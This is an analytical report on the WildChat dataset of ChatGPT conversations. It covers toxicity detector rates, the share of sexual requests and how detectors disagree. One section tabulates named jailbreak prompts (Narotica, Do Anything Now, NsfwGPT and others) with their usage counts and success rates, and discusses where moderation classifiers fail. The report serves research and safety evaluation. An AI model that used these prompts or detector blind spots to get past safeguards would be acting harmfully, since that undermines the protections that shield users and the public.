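# WildChat's findings on toxic, sexual and jailbreak requests to chatbots

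## How WildChat was collected and how its toxic turns were counted

WildChat is a public collection of about one million conversations between people and ChatGPT models from April 2023 through April 2024. Wenting Zhao, Xiang Ren, Jack Hessel, Claire Cardie, Yejin Choi and Yuntian Deng built it at Cornell University, the Allen Institute for AI (a non-profit research institute) and two other American universities. They offered users free access to the models in return for permission to publish their chats. Chatbot companies mostly keep such logs private, so researchers often use WildChat to study what people type, including requests that developers train chatbots to refuse.

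*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren et al., 2024) reports that two automatic detectors marked over 10% of users' messages as toxic, most of them for sexual content. The paper counts by turn, which is one exchange made up of a user's message (the user turn) and the chatbot's reply (the chatbot turn).

Deng, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Allen Institute, hosted the chatbots that gathered the data. In *Meet Yuntian Deng* (2024), an interview published by the University of Waterloo, where he became an assistant professor in August 2024, he said the purpose was to let researchers "study real-world interactions and identify mistakes and model limitations". He did not mention toxicity in the interview.

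### From a free chatbot to a million conversations

The team ran two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host small AI applications. One passed messages to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other to GPT-4. Users didn't need to create an account or give their names. The Allen Institute for AI cautions on the project's page that these users are disproportionately software developers, and that anonymity may have encouraged chats people would avoid elsewhere.

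The team put two consent screens in front of the chat window. The most detailed description is in *(InThe)WildChat*, a 2023 draft of the paper by Zhao, Ren and colleagues that covered about 650,000 conversations. The first screen explained what the service would collect (messages, replies, and technical details of the device and connection), how the team might use the data, and that it might publish them. A pop-up then asked again about publication and sharing specifically, and the chatbot opened only if the user clicked "Yes". The team later removed 30,353 conversations from users who had not given this agreement before using the service.

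Because the service operated turn by turn, a three-turn conversation could leave several logs, each a longer copy of the last. The team compared the logs and discarded any that was just the beginning of another. For the draft, this reduced 1,770,353 logs to 697,763 complete conversations, and further cleaning left 652,139. The published version has 1,039,785 conversations, with over 2.5 million turns, from 204,736 IP addresses.

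Those addresses are an imperfect measure of the number of users, because one person can have several and a household or office can share one. Between the draft and the published version, the number of conversations rose by 59%, but the number of addresses rose by only 7% (both calculated from the totals). Either people who were already using the service supplied most of the later conversations, or the team changed how it cleaned or counted the data.

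The team used Microsoft's Presidio tool to find and remove names, phone numbers and similar details. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what people reveal to chatbots, still found deeply personal disclosures in WildChat, and the researchers alerted the dataset's maintainers before publishing.

The detectors' flags also affect who can see the data. In the draft, the team planned one release without any conversation in which either detector had flagged a turn, and a complete one for researchers who could justify a safety purpose. A much larger release, WildChat-4.8M, followed, with conversations up to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, reports huge spikes in daily traffic late in that period. It uses only the conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the activity that did not look like conversation. Researchers still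 rely on the flags. *RAW* (November 2026), a study of refusals, uses them to pick out tens of thousands of risky prompts per model.

### One turn, two detectors

Zhao and colleagues ran the text of user turns through Detoxify, an open-source classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 for severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, attacks on identity and explicit sexual content. A higher score means the text is more likely to have that trait. Because Detoxify returns only scores, the team had to choose a cut-off. They set it at 0.1, "based on initial experiments" that they do not describe.

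The same text goes to OpenAI Moderation, a classifier for sexual content, harassment, hate, self-harm and violence, which does return a yes or no. A turn counts as toxic if either detector flags it. The chatbot's reply goes through the same procedure separately, so a flagged request can have an unflagged answer.

| Share of user turns flagged by | Published version | 2023 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 8.12% | 8.56% |
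| OpenAI Moderation | 6.05% | 6.70% |
| Either detector | 10.46% | 10.82% |
| Both detectors | 3.73% | 4.44% |

In the published version, the 10.46% of user turns that were flagged amount to more than 260,000. At least one detector flagged 6.58% of the chatbots' replies, a smaller share. In the draft's monthly figures, replies were flagged more often than users' messages in April and May 2023, but the rate for replies dropped sharply after June and stayed lower. Zhao and colleagues guessed that the cause was a model update OpenAI made on 27 June.

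The two detectors often disagree. Of all the user turns with at least one flag, only about 36% have both (3.73 divided by 10.46). A fairer measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck. Two detectors that each flag few messages will agree most of the time simply because both leave most messages alone. Here they agree on 93.3% of user turns, but if their flags fell independently of each other they would still agree on 86.8%. Kappa is the part of the remaining gap that they close:

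κ = (0.933 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 0.49 is about halfway between chance-level agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1). Both the 36% and the 0.49 were calculated from the table and do not appear in the paper.

Zhao and colleagues saw the disagreement as a reason to use both detectors. They read turns that only one detector had flagged, found most of the flags correct, and concluded that the pair catches more than either would alone. That is plausible, but they do not say how many turns they read, so readers cannot work out an error margin for the 10.46% of turns that at least one detector flagged. Checking flagged turns also cannot show what both detectors missed. The share falls to 3.73% if only turns flagged by both detectors are counted.

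### How WildChat compares with other collections

The team ran OpenAI Moderation alone on other collections to see whether WildChat was unusual. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from a public site where people try out and compare chatbots. ShareGPT contains ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Volunteers wrote the prompts in Open Assistant, experts wrote those in Dolly, and a language model wrote those in Alpaca. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) later applied both of the detectors used on WildChat, with the same 0.1 cut-off for Detoxify, to 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude.

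| Flagged by OpenAI Moderation | User turns | Chatbot turns |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| ShareChat | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Open Assistant | 0.53% | 0.45% |
| ShareGPT | 0.16% | 0.28% |
| Alpaca | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Dolly | 0.00% | 0.04% |

The LMSYS-Chat-1M figure comes from a sample of only 1,000, but it is reasonably close to the rate across all the English user turns in that collection. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, checked the Moderation labels on all 1.5 million of those turns and found that 3.65% were flagged. WildChat's rate is therefore somewhat under twice that of LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection most like it.

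The gap between WildChat and ShareGPT is far wider. People's reluctance to share embarrassing chats can't be the only reason, because ShareChat also consists of shared conversations and its rate is about eighteen times ShareGPT's. The dates, languages and platforms also differ, and OpenAI may have changed its classifier between the two measurements. Detoxify gave a similar result for ShareChat, flagging 4.1% of user turns, about half of WildChat's 8.12%.

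### Where the detectors go wrong

The WildChat team's cut-off of 0.1 is far below Detoxify's usual 0.6. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) tested Detoxify on 1.25 million human-labelled comments from online news articles. At 0.6, it caught only 34.8% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the others, while a version called "unbiased" caught 69.5% and wrongly flagged 1.8%. Lowering the cut-off can only raise both rates, so the team had a decent reason to go below 0.6, though this meant more false alarms. How many more is unknown, because news comments are a different kind of text from chatbot logs.

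Only half of the turns in the WildChat draft were in English, with 18% in Chinese and 11% in Russian. When Yan and colleagues repeated the procedure, they dropped every turn in a language that Detoxify does not support. The draft mentions no such step, and scores for unsupported languages could be too high or too low.

Toxicity detectors struggle most with harmful requests that are politely worded. People mostly state their views outright on social media, but they ask chatbots questions and give them instructions, so a request for something vile can look like an ordinary one. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how badly this misleads detectors, using user messages from the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. A filter first set aside messages that were almost certainly harmless, and four researchers labelled the rest by hand. Of the 10,166 messages in the final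 set, 7.10% were toxic.

OpenAI Moderation missed nearly nine in ten of the toxic messages in this set (a recall of 11.7%), though most of what it flagged was toxic (a precision of 84.3%). It caught 10.5% of jailbreak prompts, which are messages written to make a chatbot produce what it was trained to refuse. A small model that Lin and colleagues trained on their own labelled data reached a recall of 68.7%, so the older tools did poorly largely because of the data they were trained on.

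These error rates probably don't hold for WildChat. If Moderation had the same precision and recall there, the 6.05% of user turns it flagged would imply that about 44% of all user turns were toxic, which is hard to believe. Moderation probably catches a much larger share of toxic turns in WildChat, perhaps because so many of the flagged turns are openly sexual. ToxicChat is also over 99% English and contains only the opening message of each conversation. It suggests that WildChat's count misses politely worded toxic requests, but it gives no usable estimate of how many.

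Zeng and colleagues also looked for missed turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They combined the Moderation labels with a word-pattern search for hostility and pressure aimed at the chatbot, then read 29 turns that neither method had flagged. Four should have been flagged, but the sample is so small that the true share of misses among unflagged turns could be anywhere from about 5% to 31%.

The audit included 223 turns that Moderation had flagged for harassment or hate but the word search had not. Only 8.1% were hostile to the chatbot, and most of the rest were requests for toxic text, such as racist jokes. Among flagged turns, 37.4% were exact copies of an earlier flagged turn. Percentages of turns in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M count a prompt again each time someone pastes it in.

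Toxicity detectors have improved since 2023, when OpenAI Moderation scored 20.6 on ToxicChat using F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models that also compares safety classifiers, reports F1 scores from 50.9 to 83.1 for six newer detectors on ToxicChat. The highest-scoring one, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, wrongly flagged roughly a fifth or more of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested moderation models on several public benchmarks and found that Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. A general-purpose model in the same study failed to flag a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which contains no slur or swear word.

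Some apparent errors reflect different definitions of what should be flagged. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) ran three detectors over the same therapy dialogues. ShieldGemma flagged 1%, OpenAI's classifier 2% and Llama Guard 3 28%. Llama Guard flagged so many because therapists give advice, and about nine-tenths of its flags fell under "Specialized Advice", a category that treats medical, legal and financial advice as unsafe.

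ToxicChat's human labels can be disputed in the same way. The annotators marked a request for bikini wallpapers as harmless. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that newer detectors, trained on different labels, flagged it as harmful, and describes that verdict as reasonable. Rerunning WildChat through a 2026 detector would give a different rate from 10.46%, partly because the new detector would have a different list of forbidden subjects.

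## Sexual requests: how many, in what form and from whom

Zhao and colleagues report that 88.51% of the user turns OpenAI Moderation flagged as toxic in WildChat were sexual. This is the best-known figure on sexual requests in the dataset, but it leaves out turns that only the other detector flagged, and it probably describes an earlier, smaller version of WildChat.

### Where the 88.51% comes from

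The 2023 draft by Zhao and colleagues has the same percentage, and there it follows from the other numbers. Moderation flagged 6.70% of user turns in total and 5.93% for sexual content:

5.93 / 6.70 = 0.8851

In the published version the total is 6.05%, but the sexual share is still 5.93%, which would make 98% of the flagged turns sexual. The shares for the other categories and a separate breakdown of Detoxify's flags also match the draft, although Detoxify's total fell too. The most likely explanation is that the team updated the totals but kept the draft's 88.51% figure and category tables. If so, that figure describes conversations from April to November 2023, and the paper has no equivalent for the full million.

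The draft's data support the looser claim that most flagged turns were sexual. Of the turns that either detector flagged, Moderation labelled 55% as sexual (5.93 divided by 10.82), and that figure excludes turns that only Detoxify marked as sexual.

| User turns flagged by OpenAI Moderation for | WildChat | ShareGPT | Open Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| Violence | 0.79% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
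| Harassment | 0.70% | 0.06% | 0.46% |
| Hate | 0.14% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.04% |

The WildChat categories add up to 7.61%, more than the 6.70% that Moderation flagged, because one turn can have several labels. Only 0.77% of user turns were flagged without a sexual label.

Sexual content also accounts for most of the gap in flagged content between WildChat and other collections. WildChat's harassment rate is about 1.5 times Open Assistant's, but its rate of sexual content is hundreds of times higher. Sexual content makes up about 90% of the difference between WildChat's and ShareGPT's flagged totals in the draft.

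Moderation labels messages by their text rather than their purpose, so an erotic story, a role-play with the chatbot as a lover and a request to translate a sex scene can all get the same label. Zhao and colleagues measured sexual content but did not count sexual role-play separately, so the 88.51% figure doesn't show how many people treated the chatbot as a partner.

### Mostly stories

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify English conversations from the million-conversation release by whether the user was asking for fiction and whether they were trying to get erotic content. The model was given the first three turns of each conversation. Heavy innuendo and unsuccessful attempts both counted as explicit.

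| | All English conversations | Fiction | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 573,453 | 195,271 (34% of all) | 378,182 |
| Explicit | 57,724 (10%) | 52,231 (27%) | 5,493 (1.5%) |
| Toxic | 94,870 (17%) | 67,744 (35%) | 27,126 (7.2%) |

The last column is the totals minus the fiction figures. A conversation counts as toxic here if either of WildChat's detectors flagged any turn in it. This is one reason the 17% is higher than the 10.46% of user turns that Zhao and colleagues report.

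Nine in ten explicit conversations in WildChat involved fiction, as did 71% of the toxic ones. The typical explicit request is therefore for an invented story or scene rather than, for example, for information about sex. However, the study's "fiction" label is broad, covering anything imaginative or speculative, including role-play and fan fiction (stories that borrow characters from existing works).

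The nine-in-ten figure may be slightly too high because, before running the model, the team excluded conversations with words that rarely occur in fiction requests, such as "python", "email", "midjourney" and "translate the following". The count would therefore omit an explicit prompt for the image generator Midjourney or a request to translate erotica.

To check the model's labels, the three researchers read 300 random conversations. They agreed well on which were explicit (an average kappa of 0.80). Measured against their joint verdict, the model's explicit labels had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.69, so it missed nearly a third of the explicit conversations. Correcting for both kinds of error raises the explicit share from 10% to about 12% (10.07 × 0.84 / 0.69). This correction is rough because a random sample of 300 would contain only about three dozen explicit conversations.

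In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) used the later release of 4.8 million conversations and counted individual prompts instead of whole conversations. They kept the roughly 2.56 million English prompts of at least 20 words and used a language model to pick out 275,635 that asked for a story. A second model labelled 43.5% of the story prompts as explicit, compared with 8.5% of all the prompts.

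That second model did better than the one Gupta and colleagues used, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.97 on 100 hand-labelled prompts. But its definition was wider, covering fetish content and crude humour about bodily functions as well as sex. The 43.5% and the 27% therefore measure different things, so the difference between them is not evidence that explicit requests became more common.

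Deshmukh and colleagues also sorted the stories by format. They defined role-play as an exchange in which the chatbot speaks as one character and addresses the user as another. Role-play was much rarer than prose. When users edited and resubmitted a story prompt, about 65% of the edits were to requests for prose, 26% to requests for scripts and 9% to role-play (calculated from the counts for each format).

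Part of that rarity comes from the method. The instructions for picking out story prompts had the model reject role-play that was not itself a story, so much of the role-play in WildChat may never have been sorted. Explicit fiction is plainly common in WildChat, but neither study reports how many explicit requests were role-play, so the amount of sexual role-play is still unknown.

Users revised their prompts more when the story was explicit. Deshmukh and colleagues grouped each original prompt with its later revisions, and compared groups of at least five prompts from people who had written both explicit and non-explicit stories. The explicit groups were 1.78 times as large. The ratio fell to 1.54 in groups where the chatbot never refused, so retries after refusals don't fully explain the gap. These revisions also inflate counts of explicit prompts, since one person revising one erotic story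 can add dozens.

### Explicit and toxic are different labels

About a quarter of the prompts that Deshmukh and colleagues labelled explicit were labelled non-toxic in WildChat (calculated from their figures as 3.3% of 1.70 million prompts, divided by 8.5% of 2.56 million). Some of these were probably crude jokes and not sexual. Still, a researcher who removes everything labelled toxic will be left with a good deal of explicit material.

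WildChat labels 33.7% of these prompts as toxic, but only about 19% of that group were explicit. That is far below the older figure of 88.51%, even allowing for that figure's use of Moderation alone. If the toxicity label applies to whole conversations, as it does in the earlier release, a harmless prompt can get it because of something that came later. The traffic had also changed. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that 39% of the conversations in its copy of the later release began with one of a set of long, repeated templates. The most common, with about 200,000 copies, set up a chatbot persona for a group chat in the game Blockman Go.

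Automated traffic like this also affects the 8.5% figure, because a filter for English prompts of at least 20 words would let through many of the templates, which would lower the explicit share. A new count is needed to tell whether the 2023 claim that most toxic turns are sexual holds for the later release.

### A few users, most of the stories

Gupta and colleagues estimate that 2% of the people who asked for fiction in WildChat produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. They counted 10,082 people who asked for fiction, so these power users number about 200 and average more than 770 fiction conversations each.

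When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%. The 34% is a share of conversations, not people. The 7.1% is only roughly a share of people, because the one conversation counted for someone who occasionally asks for fiction could be about something else.

There is no matching figure for explicit content. Some drop seems likely, since nine in ten explicit conversations were fiction, but its size depends on how many of the heaviest users wrote erotica. The 10% does not mean that one user in ten had explicit conversations.

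One person can change the results. The most prolific fiction user started nearly the same scene, based on the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, thousands of times over several months. Conversations about that game make up 11.5% of the fiction, more than four times the share of the next most common source. Counting only one conversation per user moves the game far down the list.

Repetition was common among other heavy users too. Gupta and colleagues found that 42% of the average user's fiction prompts were repeats or near-repeats, compared with 69% for power users and 85% for the ten most prolific.

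These estimates depend on identifying which conversations came from the same person. Gupta and colleagues merged addresses in the same state if they had sent very similar opening prompts, which can wrongly combine strangers who copied the same prompt from a website. The true concentration could therefore be somewhat lower than the estimated 2% and 80%, but hardly low enough to change the conclusion.

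Two other studies also suggest that a small share of users sent many of the story requests. Deshmukh and colleagues found that the median IP address sent two story prompts, while the mean was 19. *Trust No Bot* found that writing stories and scripts was the most common task in 1,000 English conversations drawn at random, but that requests for explanations were most common in a sample of 5,000 limited to one per address. The second sample also excluded conversations with the same opening words, so some of the difference may come from having fewer copied prompts.

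### How typical WildChat's users are

Even a perfect count of people would cover only those who found this chatbot. Zhao and colleagues warn that users shared its address in several Reddit communities, so those communities may be over-represented. Their evidence that anonymity also drew more toxic chats is thin, consisting of a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, but the explanation is reasonable.

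Gupta and colleagues suggest other reasons for choosing a free chatbot without a login. Some users may have been unable to afford a subscription or may have lived where ChatGPT was unavailable. Location data partly fits the second reason, with 15.6% of users' addresses in Russia and 10.0% in China. Neither reason is related to sex, so WildChat's users are unusual in several ways.

Hicke and Tomlinson tested how unusual WildChat's conversations are by comparing them with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024, including the full histories of about 12,000 randomly sampled users. They used a language model to sort both sets by subject. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, while programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%. Overall, WildChat's mix of subjects was closest to that of Copilot's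 most active users.

Part of the difference comes from the products. Many people used Copilot like a search engine, and simple factual questions made up about half to three-fifths of its conversations. A chatbot on a site for AI developers would attract different requests.

For the same less active users, the "adult" subject accounts for 0.4% of WildChat conversations and 0.6% of Copilot's. The 0.4% is very weak evidence of how often WildChat's users asked for sexual content, even though it seems to contradict the other findings. Hicke and Tomlinson probably used a version of WildChat without the flagged conversations. They started with about 3.2 million conversations, a third fewer than the 4.7 million that Deshmukh and colleagues had, and about a third of the prompts in the fuller version have the toxicity label. The model also had to choose one subject per conversation, so it could have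 classified an erotic story as creative writing.

Willison (2024), in *What do people really ask chatbots?*, summarises a Washington Post analysis of 458 randomly chosen WildChat queries. Creative writing and role-play made up 21%, followed by homework help at 18%. The 21% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so it is still well below the 34% that Gupta and colleagues found for fiction. Different definitions or sampling methods could explain the gap.

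Figures from chatbot companies are far lower. In *ChatGPT’s most searched*, De Vynck reports on a 2025 study in which OpenAI sorted more than a million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Games and role-play, a category that includes treating the chatbot as an "AI girlfriend", made up 0.4%, and another 1.9% were about relationships, feelings and personal reflections.

The 0.4% is good evidence that role-play was a small part of ordinary ChatGPT use, but much weaker evidence about sexual requests. An erotic short story would more naturally be classed as writing, the second-largest category in OpenAI's study. Explicit requests in WildChat are mostly for fiction, so the 0.4% and WildChat's 10% measure different kinds of request.

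Gupta and colleagues are suspicious of the company reports because recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic or pornographic content, even though OpenAI has announced plans to offer it. They think the companies may have counted such conversations under a broader category, and note that the companies have little commercial reason to be more open. Deshmukh and colleagues add that nobody outside the companies can verify the published statistics. OpenAI used its own AI to classify the conversations so that its researchers would not have to read them, which protects users but makes mistakes harder to spot.

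These objections are fair, but the true share could still be far below WildChat's. A company could leave erotica out of a report because it is embarrassing or because it is rare. Microsoft's Copilot data does have a category for pornography, and its share is only 0.6%, although outsiders cannot check that figure either.

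## Jailbreak prompts and other attempts at misuse

Zhao and colleagues report that many of the jailbreak prompts in WildChat were exact copies of text circulating online, and they think social media helped to spread them. For each of the seven most prominent prompts, they counted how often it appeared, how many users sent it and how often it worked. They do not say what share of all jailbreak attempts were copies.

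| Jailbreak prompt | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 61.82% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 15.83% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68.34% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 65.91% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 60.78% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38.42% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71.16% |

Uses per user is the second column divided by the third. A "user" here is an IP address. Some addresses may have sent more than one of the prompts, so at most 1,297 addresses, or 0.7% of those in the 2023 draft, sent any of them.

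Narotica accounted for 40% of the uses, from only 211 addresses. Do Anything Now reached the most users (531) but had the lowest success rate. The two least successful prompts also had the fewest uses per user. Perhaps people gave up on prompts that failed, though seven prompts are too few to establish that.

Every count and success rate in the table is the same in the draft and the published version, so the table almost certainly covers April to November 2023, like the 88.51% figure for sexual content.

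### What counted as success

The team counted a jailbreak as successful if either Detoxify or OpenAI Moderation flagged the chatbot's reply. This test avoids the need for people to read thousands of replies, but it only detects text that looks toxic and doesn't show whether the chatbot gave the user something it should have withheld.

With Detoxify's cut-off at 0.1, the test could count a harmless reply with some swearing as a success, and it would count a calm, accurate answer to a dangerous question as a failure. The test also covers only the first reply, so if the chatbot gave a harmless acknowledgement and wrote the forbidden material two turns later, the team would have recorded a failure.

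These faults probably affect some prompts more than others. The names Narotica, NsfwGPT and EroticaChan refer to sexual content, which is what the detectors flagged most often in WildChat. Weighted by number of uses, the success rate is 64% for those three prompts and 28% for the other four.

Do Anything Now's 15.83% success rate is especially hard to interpret because the table can't distinguish between two possible explanations. OpenAI may have trained its models to resist such a widely used prompt, or the people who sent it may have wanted things that neither detector flags, in which case some of the recorded failures were successes.

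The paper also has no comparison group of similar requests made without a jailbreak prompt, so it can't show how much the prompts helped people get flagged text. The draft's overall rate of 7.77% for chatbot turns is a poor substitute because it includes replies about homework and code.

The success rates combine conversations from before and after OpenAI's June 2023 model update. Most of those conversations were probably with GPT-3.5 Turbo, because the team suspended its GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 to save money. The rates are very weak evidence of how well the same prompts would work on a current model.

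### The claim in the draft's abstract

In the abstract of the 2023 draft, Zhao and colleagues made the much stronger claim that "a majority of the potentially unsafe use" came from people trying jailbreak prompts posted online, and that these prompts worked more than 70% of the time. They made the same claim in the abstract of a version with 570,000 conversations, which is still on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They dropped the claim from the final paper without giving a reason.

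The draft's own table does not support the 70%. The seven prompts have 9,845 uses in total. Multiplying each prompt's uses by its success rate gives about 5,095 successes:

5,095 / 9,845 ≈ 52%

Only JailMommy exceeds 70%, and it accounts for less than 3% of the uses. The abstract may present the best result as if it were typical.

The table gives no support to the word "majority" either. At least one detector flagged 10.82% of the draft's 1,646,031 user turns, or roughly 178,000:

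9,845 / 178,000 ≈ 5.5%

The share would be below 5.5% if the detectors missed any copies of the seven prompts. It is similar for the chatbot's replies, where the 5,095 successful jailbreaks make up about 4% of roughly 128,000 flagged replies.

Dropping the claim was right, but the table does not show that jailbreaks caused few of the toxic turns. A user can paste a jailbreak prompt once and then send many explicit messages in the same conversation, and the table counts only the prompt.

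For the seven prompts to account for a majority in this way, each use would have to come with about nine flagged user turns on average (89,000 divided by 9,845). Conversations in the draft averaged 2.52 turns. Long erotic stories could make jailbreak conversations much longer than that, but nine flagged turns per use is a lot.

Other jailbreak prompts would add to the total. If "most prominent" means most frequent, each of the others was used at most 274 times. Reaching a majority by counting copies alone would take about 290 more prompts used that often. Long conversations and many rarer prompts could still make up a majority together. Researchers with the full logs could check by finding every conversation that contains a known jailbreak prompt and counting all its flagged turns.

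### Before or after a refusal

Deshmukh and colleagues tested whether users start with a jailbreak prompt or try one after being refused, using story requests from the later release of WildChat. They linked prompts with similar wording into chains, each starting with an original request and continuing with the user's edits to it. A language model labelled the prompts that contained a jailbreak.

In these chains, 83.1% of the first jailbreak prompts were in the original request. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that users typically try jailbreaks from the start rather than in reaction to a refusal. Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where adversarial and explicit prompts came disproportionately early in sessions. This supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because the data came from a site people visited to test and compare chatbots, so they had reason to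 start probing at once.

The 83.1% is probably too high because some jailbreak prompts written in reaction to a refusal may have been counted as up-front strategies. The researchers linked two prompts into a chain if the first 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each shared at least half of their distinct three-token sequences. If the chatbot refused a short story request and the user then pasted a long jailbreak prompt in front of it, the two openings would have little in common, so the second prompt would be treated as the start of a new chain.

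People also learn from earlier refusals. If the chatbot refused to write someone's story on Monday, they might begin a different one with a jailbreak prompt on Tuesday, and the study would count that prompt as up-front. The finding is still evidence that many users arrived with a jailbreak prompt ready, but it doesn't show that earlier refusals had no influence on their decision to use one.

Some users tried to get past a refusal by resending the same prompt, without adding any jailbreak wording. When a chatbot refused a sensitive prompt, 17% of the prompts that followed repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% after other replies.

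### Misuse that toxicity detectors cannot see

Neither Detoxify nor OpenAI Moderation has a category for fraud, malware or weapons, so the paper gives no rate for such misuse. A polite request to write a phishing email could pass both detectors.

Moderation also misses harmful messages in categories it does cover. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), the paper that introduced that dataset, includes examples that Moderation did not flag. One is a few lines of code expressing a racist idea. Another asks the chatbot to continue a story in which a teacher offers to hang a pupil.

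Researchers have found other kinds of misuse in WildChat by searching for particular words. In *WildVis*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe a search tool for the logs and use it to retrace a case from an earlier study of journalists. The user had asked the chatbot to turn an existing article into a new one without making the borrowing obvious. By searching for a phrase from that request, the researchers found the user's IP address and all 15 conversations the earlier study had analysed.

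Deng and colleagues then found a new case by searching for "Visa Officer" in conversations that contained personal information. Several of these conversations came from one address, apparently that of someone at an immigration firm who had disclosed sensitive client details. Neither case depends on toxic language. But they intend the tool for exploration, and a keyword search finds only what the searcher thinks to look for. To estimate how common such misuse is, people or a suitable classifier would have to label a random sample of conversations.

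Reports from AI companies give a better idea of what criminals ask for. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. The scammers mostly used ChatGPT for fairly simple tasks such as translation. One scam centre also used it to organise schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage accounts. Most of these requests contain nothing toxic for a detector to flag, and even a person reading one message at a time could miss the fraud.

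OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which used ChatGPT to create fake dating profiles, translate messages to victims and keep records of workers' debts and fines. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, which OpenAI could combine with activity across many accounts. Researchers using WildChat have only the conversations, rough locations and some technical details.

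Political deception can look just as ordinary. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its local staff, who apparently did not know who was behind it, wrote much of its published material themselves. A detector run on that material would have found no toxic language and, in many cases, no AI-generated text.

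In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used AI to develop malware, while only 54 had used it to move between computers inside a network they had broken into.

The 67% is a share of accounts that Anthropic had already banned, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so it doesn't measure what proportion of Claude's users ask for malware. The setting also differs from WildChat's, since 80% of the people behind these accounts misused Claude Code, a tool that can write and run software. WildChat's users typed into a chat window, mostly in 2023 and 2024, so a search of its logs would miss this newer form of misuse.

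Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a wider range of cases, from December 2025 to August 2026, in seven areas: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Neither of WildChat's detectors has a category for any of these. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new and says they are not typical, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is.

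OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to carry them out, which is the closest these reports come to giving a rate. OpenAI also says people use it to identify scams millions of times a month. If both statements are right, scammers use ChatGPT a substantial number of times a month, but OpenAI does not publish the counts or say what share of all conversations they represent.

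## What the findings mean for refusals, safety training and red-teaming

Based on their toxicity figures, Zhao and colleagues suggest running several detectors, because each catches toxic turns that another misses. They also call for defences that adapt as toxic language and jailbreak prompts change. They do not say which requests a chatbot should refuse. Other people have inferred from WildChat's data most of its implications for refusals, safety training and red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it misbehave).

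The advice on detectors is sound, but using Detoxify alongside OpenAI Moderation raises the share of flagged user turns from 6.05% to 10.46%, so a team that reviewed every flag would have 73% more turns to read. A better detector can reduce that work. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that in early tests it flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones.

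The evidence for adaptive defences is weaker. The paper gives totals for seven jailbreak prompts without dates, so it does not show that the prompts changed over time, and it does not test any defence. A developer could block the many exact copies of online prompts by matching their text. But users can reword a blocked prompt, so the developer would need to update the list of blocked prompts constantly, which to that extent supports the advice to use adaptive defences.

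### Whether refusals discourage toxic requests

The rate of flagged replies dropped sharply in mid-2023 and kept falling afterwards. Zhao and colleagues attribute the sharp drop mainly to OpenAI's model update of 27 June. That is plausible, but the team also suspended its GPT-4 chatbot from July to October, which would have lowered the rate even without an update if that chatbot had produced more than its share of toxic text. The suspension probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the oldest GPT-4 version in the dataset answered 7% of all conversations, compared with 25% for the oldest GPT-3.5 version. Researchers could test the update's effect more directly by comparing how GPT-3.5 answered identical copies of jailbreak prompts before and after 27 June, which the paper does not do.

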